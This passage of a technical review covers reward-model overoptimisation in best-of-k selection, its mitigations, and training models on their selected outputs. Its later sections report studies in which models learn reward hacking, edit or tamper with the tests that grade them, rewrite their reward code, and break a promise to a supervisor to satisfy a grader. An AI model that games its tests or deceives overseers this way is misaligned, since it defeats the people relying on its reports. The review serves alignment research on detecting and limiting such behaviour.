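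This reward model is excellent by Sriraman and Block's measure, and selection loses almost nothing. Its ε is at least 0.06 by Huang and colleagues' measure, six times that of the worked example, and selection then loses nearly everything. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-k is suboptimal relies on rare answers that have a large effect on average quality but barely affect a win rate. The disagreement disappears when answers are simply right or wrong, because average quality and win rate then carry the same information.

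Win rate is a reasonable guide for choosing between two competent summaries, but a poor one for medical advice, where a single dangerous answer can do great harm.

Sriraman and Block propose a rule very close to Taylor's quantilizer to stop quality from falling as the number of samples grows. The rule samples N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M by score. With M = 16, the developer could sample 160 answers and pick from the top 10, or sample 1,600 and pick from the top 100. In their bound, M replaces k in the error term, and sampling too few answers adds only an extra 1/N. Their rule is simpler to run than Inference-Time Pessimism, and they proved it can be far better by win rate. They still expect developers who don't need this protection against a large N to prefer ordinary best-of-k.

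Wahi's five-answer example compares the rules when the reward model overrates two rare answers (proxy A). The base model's average quality is 0.309. The last two rows assume a very large number of samples.

| Rule | Quality at a cautious setting | Quality at an aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-k | 0.680 (k = 8) | 0.123 (k = 512) |
| Inference-Time Pessimism | 0.746 (β = 0.05) | 0.558 (β = 0.01) |
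| Random choice from the top 1/M | 0.793 (M = 5) | 0.363 (M = 25) |

Both alternatives can beat the best k here, and extra samples don't make them worse. But a bad choice of β or M can still erase much of the gain, and choosing well requires some knowledge of true quality.

### Choosing the setting with labelled answers

The simplest guard is to cap k. Khalaf and colleagues designed HedgeTune to find the cap from a one-time calibration set of answers with both proxy and true-quality scores. The true scores can come from people or from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every query. The k it finds may not be the best one, as the earlier counterexample showed.

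The paper also applies HedgeTune to two softer selection rules. Soft Best-of-n samples a fixed number of candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(τr), where r is its score and τ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. At τ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a very large τ gives ordinary best-of-k.

On the bread question with τ = 1, this rule would return C, the answer with the invented study, 50% of the time and B, the best answer, 30% of the time. Average quality would be 0.17, compared with −0.5 for best-of-4. But picking an answer at random would give 0.15, so nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring the reward model. HedgeTune raises τ only while higher scores still go with higher quality among the returned answers.

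The other rule, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random and returns the highest scorer. If the scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score. Best-of-Poisson can therefore imitate ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty using little compute, but it does not itself guard against errors in the proxy score. Any protection comes from choosing a moderate average number of candidates.

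In a synthetic experiment where the scores were reversed among the top 5% of answers, Soft Best-of-n with a tuned τ achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-k once k reached about 50. A second experiment tested small reward models trained on labels with 25% noise, using 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With a tuned τ, quality reached the peak of the curve without falling afterwards. Some of the reward models' scores ran counter to true quality throughout, and for those models the best setting was τ = 0, which means not using the reward model.

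Labelling every candidate is expensive. The method in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs a true-quality label for only one answer per prompt, sampled without best-of-k selection, plus a pool of unlabelled answers. It uses the pool to estimate F, the labelled answer's percentile in the reward model's ranking, then multiplies the label by about kF^(k−1), the factor by which best-of-k changes the probability of such an answer. At k = 8, this weight is 8 for a top-ranked answer and 0.06 for a median one.

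These weights make the estimate noisy, so a second model first predicts the quality of the selected answers, and the weighted labels correct its mistakes. Without this correction, the estimate in a simulation at k = 256 was wrong by 0.37 on average, even though its 95% confidence interval was only 0.004 wide. The corrected estimate was nearly unbiased, but its interval was 0.46 wide, compared with 0.05 at k = 8, because few ordinary answers rank high enough to represent the output of best-of-256.

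Schweisthal and colleagues account for this uncertainty when they choose k. For each candidate k, they calculate a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single sample. They pick the k with the highest bound, or k = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, best-of-k with the chosen k performs no worse on average than the base model, at the confidence level the developer sets.

One test of the rule used GSM8K and Qwen3.5-4B, a fairly recent model that a weak reward model can do little to improve. Always using k = 256 with the OASST reward model often did worse than no selection. The cautious rule led to fewer harmful choices than picking the k with the highest estimated quality.

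In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use the distribution of the top proxy scores to adjust the selection rule for each prompt, without any labels. When very high scores are rare, the rule is closer to best-of-k, since a more conservative rule would be unlikely to pick the few outstanding answers. When many answers score near the maximum, it is closer to the straight-line weights of Inference-Time Pessimism. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. But the distribution doesn't show whether the right answers received the high scores, so the method would apply the same rule if the reward model ranked the best answers in reverse.

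### Penalising unusual answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* assumes that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually scores. Its method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for ordinary answers from the base model. The network's predictions tend to be worse on unfamiliar answers. The method subtracts a multiple of this prediction error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. Training needs prompts and sampled answers but no quality labels.

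The researchers trained the predictor only on GSM8K and then tested it on three benchmarks. The table shows accuracy at k = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined score also beat the reward model's best result at any k, which was 79.3%. On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model's score, and choosing the most typical answer was better than choosing the one the reward model scored highest.

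Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The penalty moved the wrong answer about Sarah's laundry from first place to 996th and the correct pet-shop answer to first. But the laundry answer was also in the wrong format, which makes an answer unusual even if its reasoning is sound. The results therefore don't show how well caution detects a reasoning error in a properly formatted answer.

The penalty works less well if the predictor is either too weak or too strong. A larger predictor matched the reward model's features more closely, yet accuracy at k = 512 was 80.2%, compared with 82.2% for a similar lightweight one. The researchers think the larger network also predicted the features of unusual answers too well. Using a random network's features instead of the reward model's gave an accuracy of at most 74.9%. The method was fairly robust to the size of the penalty, but a developer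 would still need some labelled questions to choose that size.

Jinnai and colleagues' regularised best-of-n uses a similar idea but compares the candidates with one another. One version subtracts from each answer's proxy score a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between that answer and the base model's output. For a single answer and a set of samples, this is the answer's average distance from the samples, usually measured between numerical representations of their meaning. An answer unlike all the others therefore needs a much higher proxy score to be selected.

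The method needs no extra training, but *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that the computation grows with the square of k. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs to compare, while 512 make more than 130,000. This matters less at the values of k most developers use.

Both methods can reject an answer because it is unusually good. If most attempts at a hard problem fail in the same way, the correct solution may look atypical.

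### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose five models score two answers to the bread question:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: correct, with advice | 1.1, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
| C: invented study | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

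The mean still selects C. Worst-case optimisation, which uses each candidate's lowest score, selects B because one model gave C a low score for its invented study. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation, in the last column, also selects B because the models' scores for C vary widely.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested all three rules with five reward models that shared their pretraining and preference data but had different random seeds. In best-of-k, quality did not fall with either conservative rule up to k = 12,500, even with 25% label noise. It did fall with the mean when labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles improved final performance by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

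The conservative rules were enough to protect best-of-k selection in this experiment, but they only reduced PPO's overoptimisation. Preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Part of the reason may be that even best-of-12,500 can't move the outputs as far as a long PPO run.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. Their ensembles also had five members and beat single reward models under both best-of-k and PPO. Ensembles did better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some errors remained because every member made them. Depending on the task, optimisation still produced summaries that were too short or too wordy, and assistants that overused formulaic answers.

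The studies may disagree largely because they used different kinds of labels. The label noise in the first study was random, and separately trained models are likely to disagree on random mistakes. If human annotators consistently prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference, and disagreement between the models won't reveal it.

Combining scores is also difficult because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. One reward model might therefore score every answer to a prompt three points lower than another does. This doesn't affect best-of-k with a single model, but when models are combined, the lowest score for almost every answer would come from the lower-scoring model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls each pair's total score towards zero.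 Even then, they found that selecting by the lowest score worked less well than selecting by the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Fu and Xue describe versions that need less, in which the members share most of their network or developers average several models' weights into one. Both may reduce diversity, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining the members differently is worth the extra compute.

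### Training the reward model against selection

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) keep the best-of-k rule but change the reward model's scores. Their method, PET, repeatedly runs best-of-k with the current reward model and lowers the winners' scores relative to those of reference answers, while training the model to keep predicting the original human preferences. This should lower high scores only where the preference data don't support them.

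When summarising Reddit posts, best-of-k with the adjusted reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the original. Xu and colleagues proved that selection with the adjusted scores performs about as well as selection with any other reward model, provided the preference data cover the answers that the other model chooses. This guarantee doesn't extend to cases where the better answers are unlike anything in the data. PET also can't correct for mistakes in the annotators' preferences.

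### What each rule needs, and what it misses

| Rule | Outside information | Errors that can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on k, HedgeTune or tuned soft selection | True-quality labels for some sampled answers | Exploits too rare to appear in the labelled sample, or harm on a few prompts that the average hides |
| Inference-Time Pessimism, or random choice from the top 1/M | None to run, but labels to choose β or M | Common answers with undeserved high scores |
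| Best-of-Tails | None beyond the scores | Errors that leave the distribution of scores unchanged |
| Caution | Ordinary answers to similar prompts | Wrong answers that look ordinary |
| Regularised best-of-n | A measure of similarity between texts | Exploits that resemble the other candidates |
| Ensembles | More reward models, preferably with different pretraining | Errors that every member shares |
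| PET | The original preference data and reference answers | Errors that the preference data support |

No rule that uses only answers and proxy scores can guard against every error. Two prompts can have identical candidates and scores, with the top answer excellent for one and worthless for the other. Such a rule must treat both the same way, so it will be wrong on at least one. Huang and colleagues prove that for any rule of this kind, there are cases where the shortfall is at least ¼√(Cε²), however many samples it uses. Only a more accurate reward model or better coverage by the base model can lower that limit.

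Some of these rules fail on Wahi's proxy B, which overrates the most common answer. Inference-Time Pessimism with β = 0.05 lowers average quality from 0.309 for a single sample to 0.109, and choosing at random from the top fifth lowers it to zero. Caution would probably not help either, because the overrated answer is the most typical one. With enough labelled answers, Schweisthal and colleagues' rule would find no k that improves on a single sample and would fall back to k = 1, leaving quality at 0.309.

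## Training a model on its selected outputs

A small k limits how often selection returns an exploit, but only while the model's weights stay fixed. Many developers then train the model on the selected answers, so the next round of selection starts from a model that is already more likely to produce answers the reward model overrates. If each round of training reproduced the distribution of selected answers exactly, five rounds of best-of-4 would have the same effect as best-of-1,024.

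### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

RAFT, the method that Dong and colleagues proposed in 2023, repeats three steps:

1. Sample k answers to each prompt in a batch (2,048 prompts in their experiments).
2. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to imitate those answers, then start again with the new model.

Training a model on its selected outputs was intended as a more stable alternative to PPO that needs less memory. It uses the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning, and its three steps (sampling outputs, scoring them, and fine-tuning on the best) can run separately, so only one network has to be in memory at a time instead of PPO's four.

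Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With k = 32, the average proxy score rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 and 2.16 for two PPO runs with different KL penalties. The RAFT model also stayed more fluent, as measured by perplexity on held-out answers. Under PPO, perplexity usually worsened quickly as the score rose. RAFT training took about 7 hours, compared with 8.7 for the fastest PPO run.

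These results are good evidence that RAFT is stable but weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the main measure of success was the proxy score itself. People compared the finished models on 100 prompts and preferred RAFT to the PPO model with the stronger penalty by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They also preferred it to the PPO model with the weaker penalty, by 44 to 32, but that difference could be due to chance. Nobody judged the models from earlier rounds, so the comparison doesn't show whether quality had already peaked. Because of memory limits, PPO training also updated only a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated the whole model.

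Meta used the same technique on a larger scale for Llama 2, also in 2023. It trained the first four versions of the chat model with rejection-sampling fine-tuning alone, then ran PPO on top of a model trained that way. According to Meta's report, the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Selection draws many answers to each prompt from the same model, while PPO draws one answer per prompt but updates the model as it goes. Repeating the rounds of selection and fine-tuning reduces this difference, the report adds.

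One version of Llama 2 also got worse at writing rhyming poems when its developers trained only on answers selected from the latest model. This was not a collapse, nor was it clearly reward hacking. The developers fixed it by adding the best answers from earlier rounds to the training data.

### How the rounds multiply

Suppose the model learns to reproduce its best-of-k answers exactly, and the reward model never changes. Write u for an answer's percentile in the original base model's ranking. After one round, the chance that the model's answer falls at or below u is u^k, because all k candidates had to fall there. In the second round, k answers from the new model all have to fall at or below u, which has probability (u^k)^k, or u^(k²). After t rounds,

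$$P(\text{percentile} \le u) = u^{k^t}$$

which is the formula for best-of-k^t from the original model. It works like a knockout tournament. Sixteen players split into four groups of four, the group winners meet in a final, and the best of the sixteen wins, just as if all of them had played at once.

The table follows an exploit that has the top score and starts at 1 in 1,000 answers.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent k | Samples used per prompt | KL divergence, in nats | Share of answers that are the exploit |
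|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 | 12 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 4.55 | 23% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.93 | 64% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 24 | 7.32 | 98% |

The samples column matters most because repeated rounds of training remove a practical limit on selection. At answer time, selection is hard to overdo because a very large k takes too much compute. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, where quality peaked at k = 32, a developer would have needed roughly 60,000 samples per prompt to lose the whole gain. Eight rounds of training on best-of-4 outputs are equivalent to best-of-65,536 but use only 32 samples per prompt.

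In Wahi's five-answer example, proxy A overrates two rare answers. One round of training on best-of-8 outputs raises average quality from 0.309 to 0.680. A second round, equivalent to best-of-64, lowers it to 0.354, and a third, equivalent to best-of-512, lowers it to 0.123. The proxy score rises every round, reaching 0.776, 0.933 and then 0.994. A developer who tested best-of-8 thoroughly, found it helpful and then trained on its output three times would end up with a worse model than they started with.

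### What happens with real models

Real models don't imitate their selected outputs perfectly. RAFT with k = 32 typically converged after 10 to 12 rounds. With perfect imitation, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-10^15. But the finished model's average proxy score was 2.29, lower than the starting model achieved with a single round of best-of-8 (2.48) or best-of-32 (3.43).

Imperfect learning slows the growth of an exploit without necessarily stopping it. Suppose that after each round a fraction a of the model's answers follow the best-of-k distribution and the rest are as before. While the exploit is rare, its share grows by a factor of about

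$$1 + a(k-1)$$

per round instead of k. With k = 4 and a = 0.5, that is 2.5 per round, or about 98-fold over five rounds instead of nearly 1,000-fold. Three more rounds would make up most of the difference.

The average score may also be a poor guide to how fast exploits spread, because fine-tuning copies some features of the winning answers better than others. Some answers win through a lucky choice of words that suits one prompt and teaches the model nothing about the next. But a habit that the reward model overrates everywhere, such as citing a study, recurs across thousands of training examples, so the model can learn it easily. Training on selected answers could therefore average out the reward model's random errors while preserving its systematic ones. Dong and colleagues' results are a weak test of this, but mildly reassuring. Answers grew from 145 to 156 on their length measure, so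 a preference for long answers hadn't become dominant.

Best-of-k can make an exploit at most k times as common in the training data as in the base model's answers, but generalisation also removes this limit, because a model trained on that data can produce the exploit on prompts where the base model never did. The limit is even less relevant when one model is trained on another's selected answers, since a smaller model might almost never have written the larger one's exploits by itself. Meta trained its smaller Llama 2 models on answers selected from the largest, and Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on answers selected from LLaMA-7B. GPT-Neo's score rose to 0.74 with LLaMA-7B's selected answers, but only to 0.21 with its own.

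Updating the reward model between rounds is the best defence. After three rounds, the exploit in the table makes up 6.2% of answers. If annotators then compared 1,000 random pairs of the current model's answers, about 120 pairs would include the exploit, compared with two before training began. If they marked it down and the new reward model ranked it last, the next round of best-of-4 would return it only when all four candidates were exploits, about once in 67,000 prompts. Meta's developers collected new comparisons on the answers of each new version of their model.

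This works only for errors that annotators can recognise, which may not include a plausible invented study.

### Imitating the whole distribution

RAFT trains a model to copy winning answers one at a time. BOND, which Sessa and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model to match the probabilities that best-of-k would give, by minimising a mixture of two KL divergences. The forward divergence penalises the model for leaving out answers that best-of-k often returns, as copying the winners also does, and the backward divergence penalises it for giving answers that best-of-k would rarely return. BOND can therefore use losing answers as well as winning ones.

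Zhang and colleagues, whose filters for PPO's training samples are described above, compared both methods with PPO on code. They started every method from the same fine-tuned version of DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter coding model and used the same reward model for every method that needed one. The table shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The LeetCode problems come from programming contests and are harder.

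| Method | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.2% | 15.2% |
| RAFT | 76.9% | 17.8% |
| BOND, four rounds | 80.8% | 30.0% |
| PPO on all sampled answers | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| PPO on the best answer only | 75.8% | 16.8% |
| PPO on the best answer and a random other | 82.9% | 33.0% |
| PPO on the best and worst answers | 82.4% | 30.4% |

BOND did about as well as PPO on all sampled answers, while RAFT barely improved on the starting model. Imitating best-of-k can evidently achieve most of PPO's gains on these tasks, but copying the selected answers isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BOND benefits from learning less from answers with unreliable scores. The backward term may also help, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

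### Why PPO needs the losing answers

Training on only the best answer eliminated nearly all of PPO's gain. The resulting model solved about 21 fewer of the 160 LeetCode problems than the model trained with PPO on all the answers. A model trained on the best answer and a random other one solved about five more than the model trained on all the answers. That difference could easily be chance on so few problems, although the same filter also gave better results on HumanEval.

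PPO does badly when trained only on winners because it learns from the gap between an answer's score and the score the value model predicted. On the bread question, answers A, B, C and D score 0.4, 1.1, 1.6 and −0.8, an average of about 0.6. Once the value model has learned to predict that average, C has an advantage of about 1.0 and D one of about −1.4. If the batch contains only C, the value model learns to predict 1.6 and C's advantage shrinks to zero, so PPO stops making C more likely and never makes D less likely. Across many prompts, the value model learns to predict a typical winning score, so PPO makes winners that score slightly below it less likely, even if they are good answers.

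Imitation avoids this problem because it makes every answer in the training data more likely and, since probabilities sum to one, other answers less likely. RAFT can therefore learn from the selected answers alone, though slowly.

Keeping the best and worst answers restores the contrast. With C and D in the batch, the value model predicts 0.4, and the advantages are +1.2 and −1.2. Zhang and colleagues argue that this filter also helps because the reward model is less reliable in the middle of its range. In a result that supports this, PPO with filtering reached about the same proxy score as PPO on all the answers but produced more correct programs. More of its apparent gain was real, so filtering reduced reward hacking.

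But none of these filters would have helped with the bread question, because they all keep the highest-scoring answer. They help when high scores are mostly deserved. If some of the top-ranked answers are exploits, PPO on the best and worst answers would give the model a very clear signal to learn them.

### When every selected answer is honest

Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to limit reward hacking because the selected answers can be checked before the model is trained on them. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, found that a model can learn to hack even from answers that pass such a check.

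In one experiment, researchers gave a model coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, and a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. They discarded every solution that hacked the tests, for example by adding a special case for the faulty test, and fine-tuned the model on the rest with the system prompt removed. The trained model hacked more often than before, even on new problems of the same kind.

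The training set had only 146 examples, so Azarbal could check many by hand. Azarbal found and removed two or three hacks that an automated judge had missed. The model most likely learned from the reasoning that came before the honest solutions. It mentioned a test case in about 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. Of ten traces that Azarbal sampled, seven seemed harmless, one was borderline and two were clearly suspicious.

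The experiment differs importantly from ordinary best-of-k because its system prompt led the model to think about hacking. A developer who samples from a normal prompt would get less of this reasoning, but some models produce it unprompted, and a filter that checks only the final answer would let it through. Azarbal describes a reverse approach that may help, which is to sample answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then train on them with more permissive prompts. The model should then learn to behave well even when a prompt allows misbehaviour.

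Filters also miss some hacks. Wang (2026) describes Countdown-Code, an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the code that tests the solution. Because the environment records both the test result and whether the mathematics is right, it measures hacking exactly. Models learned to hack during supervised fine-tuning even when hacking examples made up a small fraction of the data. In an earlier example, best-of-16 over a million prompts returned about 1,600 copies of a 1-in-10,000 exploit. That is 0.16% of the data, which may or may not be enough to teach hacking, but if the model imitated the data perfectly, a second round of best-of-16 would raise the share to about 2.5%.

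Hacking learned on one task can also spread to others. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. It used expert iteration, which, like RAFT, repeatedly samples answers and fine-tunes the model on the successful ones. Models trained on the easier loopholes exploited more of the later ones, and occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their reward without being trained to do so.

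### Learning to please the grader

A model that learns to work out what its grader will reward can find new exploits, rather than only repeating one it has already learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. It is difficult to measure because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

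To solve this, they changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how a model should act, so a difference in behaviour between the copies would show whose wishes the model followed.

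Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
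| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents. Most of the effect therefore came from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty, which largely stopped lying.

The same trend appeared with harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, so later versions weren't simply more responsive to any authority they had read about.

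Training on hackable tasks strengthened the models' tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred coding style. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train two open models, which learned to edit the tests they were meant to pass. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to do that.

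The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to get the method working, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

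### Could selection and training produce it too?

Best-of-k at answer time can't make a model reward-seeking, because it doesn't change the weights. It can return a reward-seeking answer if the base model writes one, but returning that answer doesn't affect how the model responds to later prompts.

Training on selected answers does build up. Suppose a share z of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and that these pass the grader's check with probability x, while the others pass with probability y. If the developer keeps only answers that pass and the model imitates them perfectly, the new share z′ satisfies

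$$\frac{z'}{1-z'} = \frac{z}{1-z}\cdot\frac{x}{y}$$

Each round of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by x/y, where x is the pass rate of reward-seeking answers and y is the pass rate of other answers. If reward-seeking starts at 1% of answers and passes 60% of the time, compared with 40% for other reasoning, it reaches 57% of answers after 12 rounds. A larger k hardly changes this, because selection on a pass/fail score can at best pick a passing answer.

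The growth stops if the model learns to pass just as often without thinking about the grader. *Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning, describes a competition between reward-seeking and task-specific skills. Reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves faster. More varied training can favour reward-seeking, since a skill learned on one task may help only there, while asking what the grader checks may help on all of them. As a commenter pointed out, arithmetic also helps on many tasks, so varied training should favour useful general skills as well. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that the two kinds of skill are completely separate.

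Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more formal account called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it against several reinforcement learning setups. They want to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common so that developers can address the cause.

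The odds formula requires only that a trait makes answers more likely to pass selection and that the model learns from the answers that pass, so it doesn't depend on PPO. Repeated selection and training should therefore produce reward-seeking under the same conditions as reinforcement learning, though perhaps more slowly, since imitating the selected answers seems to be a weaker way to learn.

Højmark and colleagues have shown that filtering and imitation can deliberately train a model to side with its grader. To validate their test, they told gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf, kept only the attempts whose final action matched the grader's stated preference, and rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared to be the model's own goal. After fine-tuning on these attempts, the model sided strongly with the grader. In a test where the grader's preferences conflicted with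 users', the share of answers in the grader's preferred style differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies of the model.

That model wrote its training data under instructions to please the grader, but ordinary selection could favor this tendency only if it already appeared in some of the model's own answers. Running the same test after each round of a method like RAFT, and on PPO checkpoints with matching proxy scores, would show whether selection favors it.
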